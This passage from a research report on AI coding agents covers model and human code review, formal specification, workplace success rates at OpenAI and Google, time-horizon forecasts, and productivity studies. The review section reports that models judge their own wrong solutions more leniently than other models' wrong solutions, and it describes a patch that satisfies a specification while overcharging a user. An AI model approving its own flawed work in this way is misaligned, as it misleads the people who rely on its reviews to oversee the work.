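| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

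At medium effort, Haiku rejected 20% of the correct patches, the highest rate in the study. If 83% of patches are correct before review, 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort would be correct.

Some of the apparent false passes may have been sound decisions, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses model reviewers.

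Models often judge their own code more leniently than code by other models. The three GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong solutions. They also rejected fewer of their own correct solutions, so they were more willing to approve their own work whether or not it was right. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong solutions and 75% of other models'. For four of the ten models, any difference was too small to detect.

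Part of this preference may come from coding style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models chose Claude's 63% to 64% of the time. After the researchers gave all the code a uniform style, they found no reliable preference. Standardising the style before review might therefore reduce this bias, but it would not correct a reviewer's misunderstanding of the request.

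The evidence on reviewers from the same model family as the agent is less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrated other models from the same company because they agreed on wrong answers, but it used a general benchmark, not code review. The comparisons of a model with itself do not show how it rates related models.

The reviewer's ability also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review and rewrite solutions to 116 programming contest problems without running the code. GPT-5.5's drafts passed 71.6% of the time. This rose to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Opus's own drafts passed 91.4% of the time. Reviewing them itself made no difference, but GPT-5.5's review lowered the rate to 82.8%. Opus writing the code alone had a slightly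 higher pass rate than Opus reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, and it cost about half as much.

Reviews by two different models may still find more errors than two reviews by the same model. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of planted errors, compared with 56.7% when a different model did one of the reviews. The mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the reviewers' ability rather than their independence. Song also could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

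### Human review

A maintainer can judge whether a change suits the project, which may depend on things that are not covered by the request or the tests. METR's study with project maintainers doesn't show what share of faults people catch, because METR did not plant known faults for them to find.

Code review takes skilled people's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

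People can also help without reading the code, by trying the program and telling the agent when something is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by sending the agent a bare "verification failed" message after each failed request and giving it one chance to repair its work. On average, the share of 20-request series that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But the repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per series, and the share of series in which the agent broke a working feature rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

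More specific feedback worked better in a separate experiment, where telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 points. In the main experiment, the hidden tests triggered every message, so a person who overlooks some faults would help less.

### Formal proof

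Formal proof can cover every possible input, including those no test would try. Someone writes the requirement in an exact language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms each step of an argument that the code meets it. For the expenses program, the specification might be:

for every bill B and every group of n people, share₁ + share₂ + … + shareₙ = B

The patch that overcharges one club member meets this specification, so a correct proof would approve it. To rule it out, the specification needs another condition:

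largest share − smallest share ≤ 0.01

A proof shows that the code meets the written specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification says what the user wanted, for example about who pays an extra cent. If the agent writes both the specification and the code, it can misunderstand the request in the same way in both, as it can when it writes tests for its own code.

Models can write accurate specifications for small problems. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns requests into formal specifications, mainly to prove, before an agent starts work, that a task's tests contradict its request. On VERINA, a set of 187 competition-style programming tasks with human-written specifications, Lean proved that 180 of the system's specifications (96.3%) were equivalent to the human ones. This result doesn't show how often agents can write a program and prove that it meets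 a specification.

Larger projects are harder to verify this way. Zhong and colleagues point out that formal benchmarks mostly use standalone functions, because the code must be in a verification language and people must write the reference specifications by hand. The 96.3% is therefore weak evidence of whether agents could specify a whole application with many dependencies.

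## What agents complete in real workplaces

Unlike benchmark tasks, which have fixed instructions and a pass mark, the jobs people give agents at work aren't designed as tests, and sometimes only the person who asked can tell whether the result is useful. In 2026, AI companies began to publish success rates for such jobs, using data from their own staff.

### OpenAI's research staff

The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

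The completion rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's headline figures with others from the same study, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A training run produces a new version of a model, and inference and serving code runs finished models for users.

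| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broader categories and may overlap with the others.

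OpenAI explained its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the success rates too high if successes usually leave clear evidence, such as merged code, while failures often end with the researcher giving up without comment. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so the two reports' figures may not be comparable.

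An AI rater's results also depend on what it counts as success, as in the gap between 89% and 34% in Anthropic's Claude Code data. Human help also makes a difference. In the six months covered by OpenAI's September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of job, monitoring training runs and writing inference code, and the success rate for each stayed at the figure in the table. If monitoring grew from 20% of the jobs to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

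There are signs of such a shift. In September, OpenAI reported that agents' output had grown notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate. OpenAI could separate these effects from real improvement by giving each new model the same set of past tasks.

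Some evidence from OpenAI does not rely on a classifier. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance declined in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Researchers apparently find the agents' technical help good enough that they ask colleagues less often.

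### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

Naam argues that workplace data contradict the forecasts people draw from METR's time-horizon chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Google released its data with its model Gemini 4 Argon, and the data cover a single period. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

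For comparison, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to predict what METR's 80% horizon would be for current models. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five additional points on the index. The predictions are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its workplace figure, and 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times its figure. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, overestimates the length of real tasks by more than 100 times in its original scenario.

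A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, agents at work would reach a given task length about 20 months later than agents on the benchmark. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark predictions did.

Differences in how people measure a task's length could explain much of the gap. METR's human times are for people new to the code, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a job it counts as one hour could be several hours in METR's suite. Naam acknowledges this but notes that the gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten would still leave agents at OpenAI about a factor of 3 below the prediction, and those at Google about a factor of 4.

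The definition of success could explain the rest. When METR used maintainers' decisions instead of hidden tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon shrank about sixfold. The two differences together would more than explain Naam's gaps if both applied in full. But ten is the top of the range for experts, and neither figure comes from OpenAI or Google.

Naam's results also depend on his choice of an 80% success rate. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's published rates into rough horizons for both 50% and 80%. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. These are one doubling apart, so the slope for October is:

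b = ln(0.46 ÷ 0.54) − ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = 0.46

The same calculation for March gives a slope of 0.69, and the two curves give these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled in about five months, similar to METR's benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below two hours, where the data begin, and two points are too few to check the curve's shape. Still, agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

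The 80% figure is more useful for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that a chart based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. Naam's choice of the 80% figure is therefore reasonable for deciding what to delegate, but it makes progress look slower than the 50% figure does.

Workplace tasks also pose difficulties that a benchmark leaves out. Lee points out that these tasks often connect to other tasks, that goals can change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. An agent can complete the original request and still fail because the researcher now needs something else.

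The measured success rate also depends on which tasks people choose to give agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Someone with that many agents can give one of them a job it will probably fail, since a failed attempt may take only a few minutes of the person's attention. Such attempts lower the success rate even if they help the researcher. Other researchers may raise the rate by avoiding jobs they expect agents to fail.

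Kwa answered METR's earlier critics by arguing that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon. The same argument applies to Naam, because a large but steady gap between benchmark and workplace performance would not change that trend. Naam can reply that the gap is widening, but his evidence covers a few months at one company, while the mix of delegated work was changing. His data strongly support the claim that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of job people can safely hand over, but only weakly support the claim that agents are improving more slowly at work than on benchmarks.

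### More code, but not many more releases

Success rates do not measure whether people get more done with AI. METR tested this in early 2025 by having 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. Their mistaken impression is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own speed.

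METR then ran a follow-up study. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to include.

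Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises three tasks during the same hour, timing each task separately gives a total of three hours, although the person spent only one. METR is therefore exploring other methods, including automated analysis of agents' session records.

In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues linked coding agents to 2.09 times as many pull requests. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the versions a project makes available to its users, by only 30%.

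For example, a team that used to make 100 changes and 10 releases a year would make 280 changes and 13 releases with AI. At the old rate, 13 releases would need only 130 changes, so the added releases don't account for the other 150. This example shows the gap at its widest because it uses the study's highest figure, a 180% increase in changes.

Some of the 150 changes may be waiting for review. If a team opened 2.09 times as many pull requests and each needed 11.8% more rounds of review, as in the study of review conversations mentioned earlier, its reviewers would have 2.3 times as many rounds to do. Unless the team added reviewers or reviewed less carefully, unfinished changes would pile up.

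A release also requires work other than writing code. People have to decide what to build, combine everyone's changes and test the result. If writing code took 36% of the time behind a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast would allow only 30% more releases:

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.30

OpenAI describes a similar limit in its research. A new idea improves a model only after people have designed it, evaluated it, built the means to test it at scale and added it to a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. As agents take over some steps, people spend more time on the ones hardest to automate.

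Rework increases the number of code changes but not the number of releases. For example, the faulty code behind the Bun port's 19 regressions and the fixes that replaced it both count as coding activity. According to TechRadar, work that agents appear to have completed at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

People also write code that they turn out not to need. OpenAI's researchers report that they can now try an experimental tool in one day instead of several, so they can try more tools and discard most of them. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. An experiment that rules out a bad idea is useful, but it does not lead to a release. Finally, some of the extra changes may have been released, because a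 release can contain more than it used to. The totals for activity and releases do not show how much each explanation contributes.

### Are AI companies progressing faster?

If agents greatly speed up research, the companies that build them should be improving their models faster. The evidence so far is mixed. Progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's own version. The two versions use different benchmarks, so this small difference may not be real. Over the five months to October, the daily running time of OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, a far larger increase than that in the rate of progress on the index.

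*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, found that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, although some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than to work alone.

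That estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that easily checked tasks could exaggerate the improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

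Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls in October, putting their own speed-up from the latest model at up to 12 times. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. Speeding up individual researchers also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, for example if everyone is waiting for the same computers.

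### What people can hand over

An agent that usually fails can still save time. If a person would need *h* minutes for a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing it and checking the result takes *c* minutes:

expected time saved = p × h − c

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating a three-hour task to it saves 63 minutes on average when explaining the task and checking the result take 20 minutes. If harder checking raises those 20 minutes to 90, delegating wastes 7 minutes on average. This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that the person then starts again without using any of the agent's work. The harm from an undetected failure could far outweigh the time saved, while a partly correct attempt could still be useful.

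This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail at most of their longer tasks. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

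In OpenAI's figures, agents are most reliable at monitoring and answering technical questions, but people still cannot leave either entirely to them. At a 79% success rate, five monitoring tasks would all succeed only 31% of the time if their outcomes were independent. A wrong answer to a technical question often does little harm, because the researcher tries the suggested fix and finds that it fails. A missed warning in a training run could waste days of computing, so serious faults need an automatic alarm as well. People can also trust agents with more when a project already has thorough tests, as Bun did, because the tests leave fewer results for people to check.

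Agents still need close supervision when they work on inference code or on environments for training and evaluation, because they fail at about three quarters of this work. Mistakes in an evaluation environment are a particular problem because researchers may use its scores to judge other work. OpenAI's researchers also complained of low-quality output, or "AI slop", which they said they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale.

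People still make most of the decisions about what to build. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. The researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One pretraining researcher thought he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.
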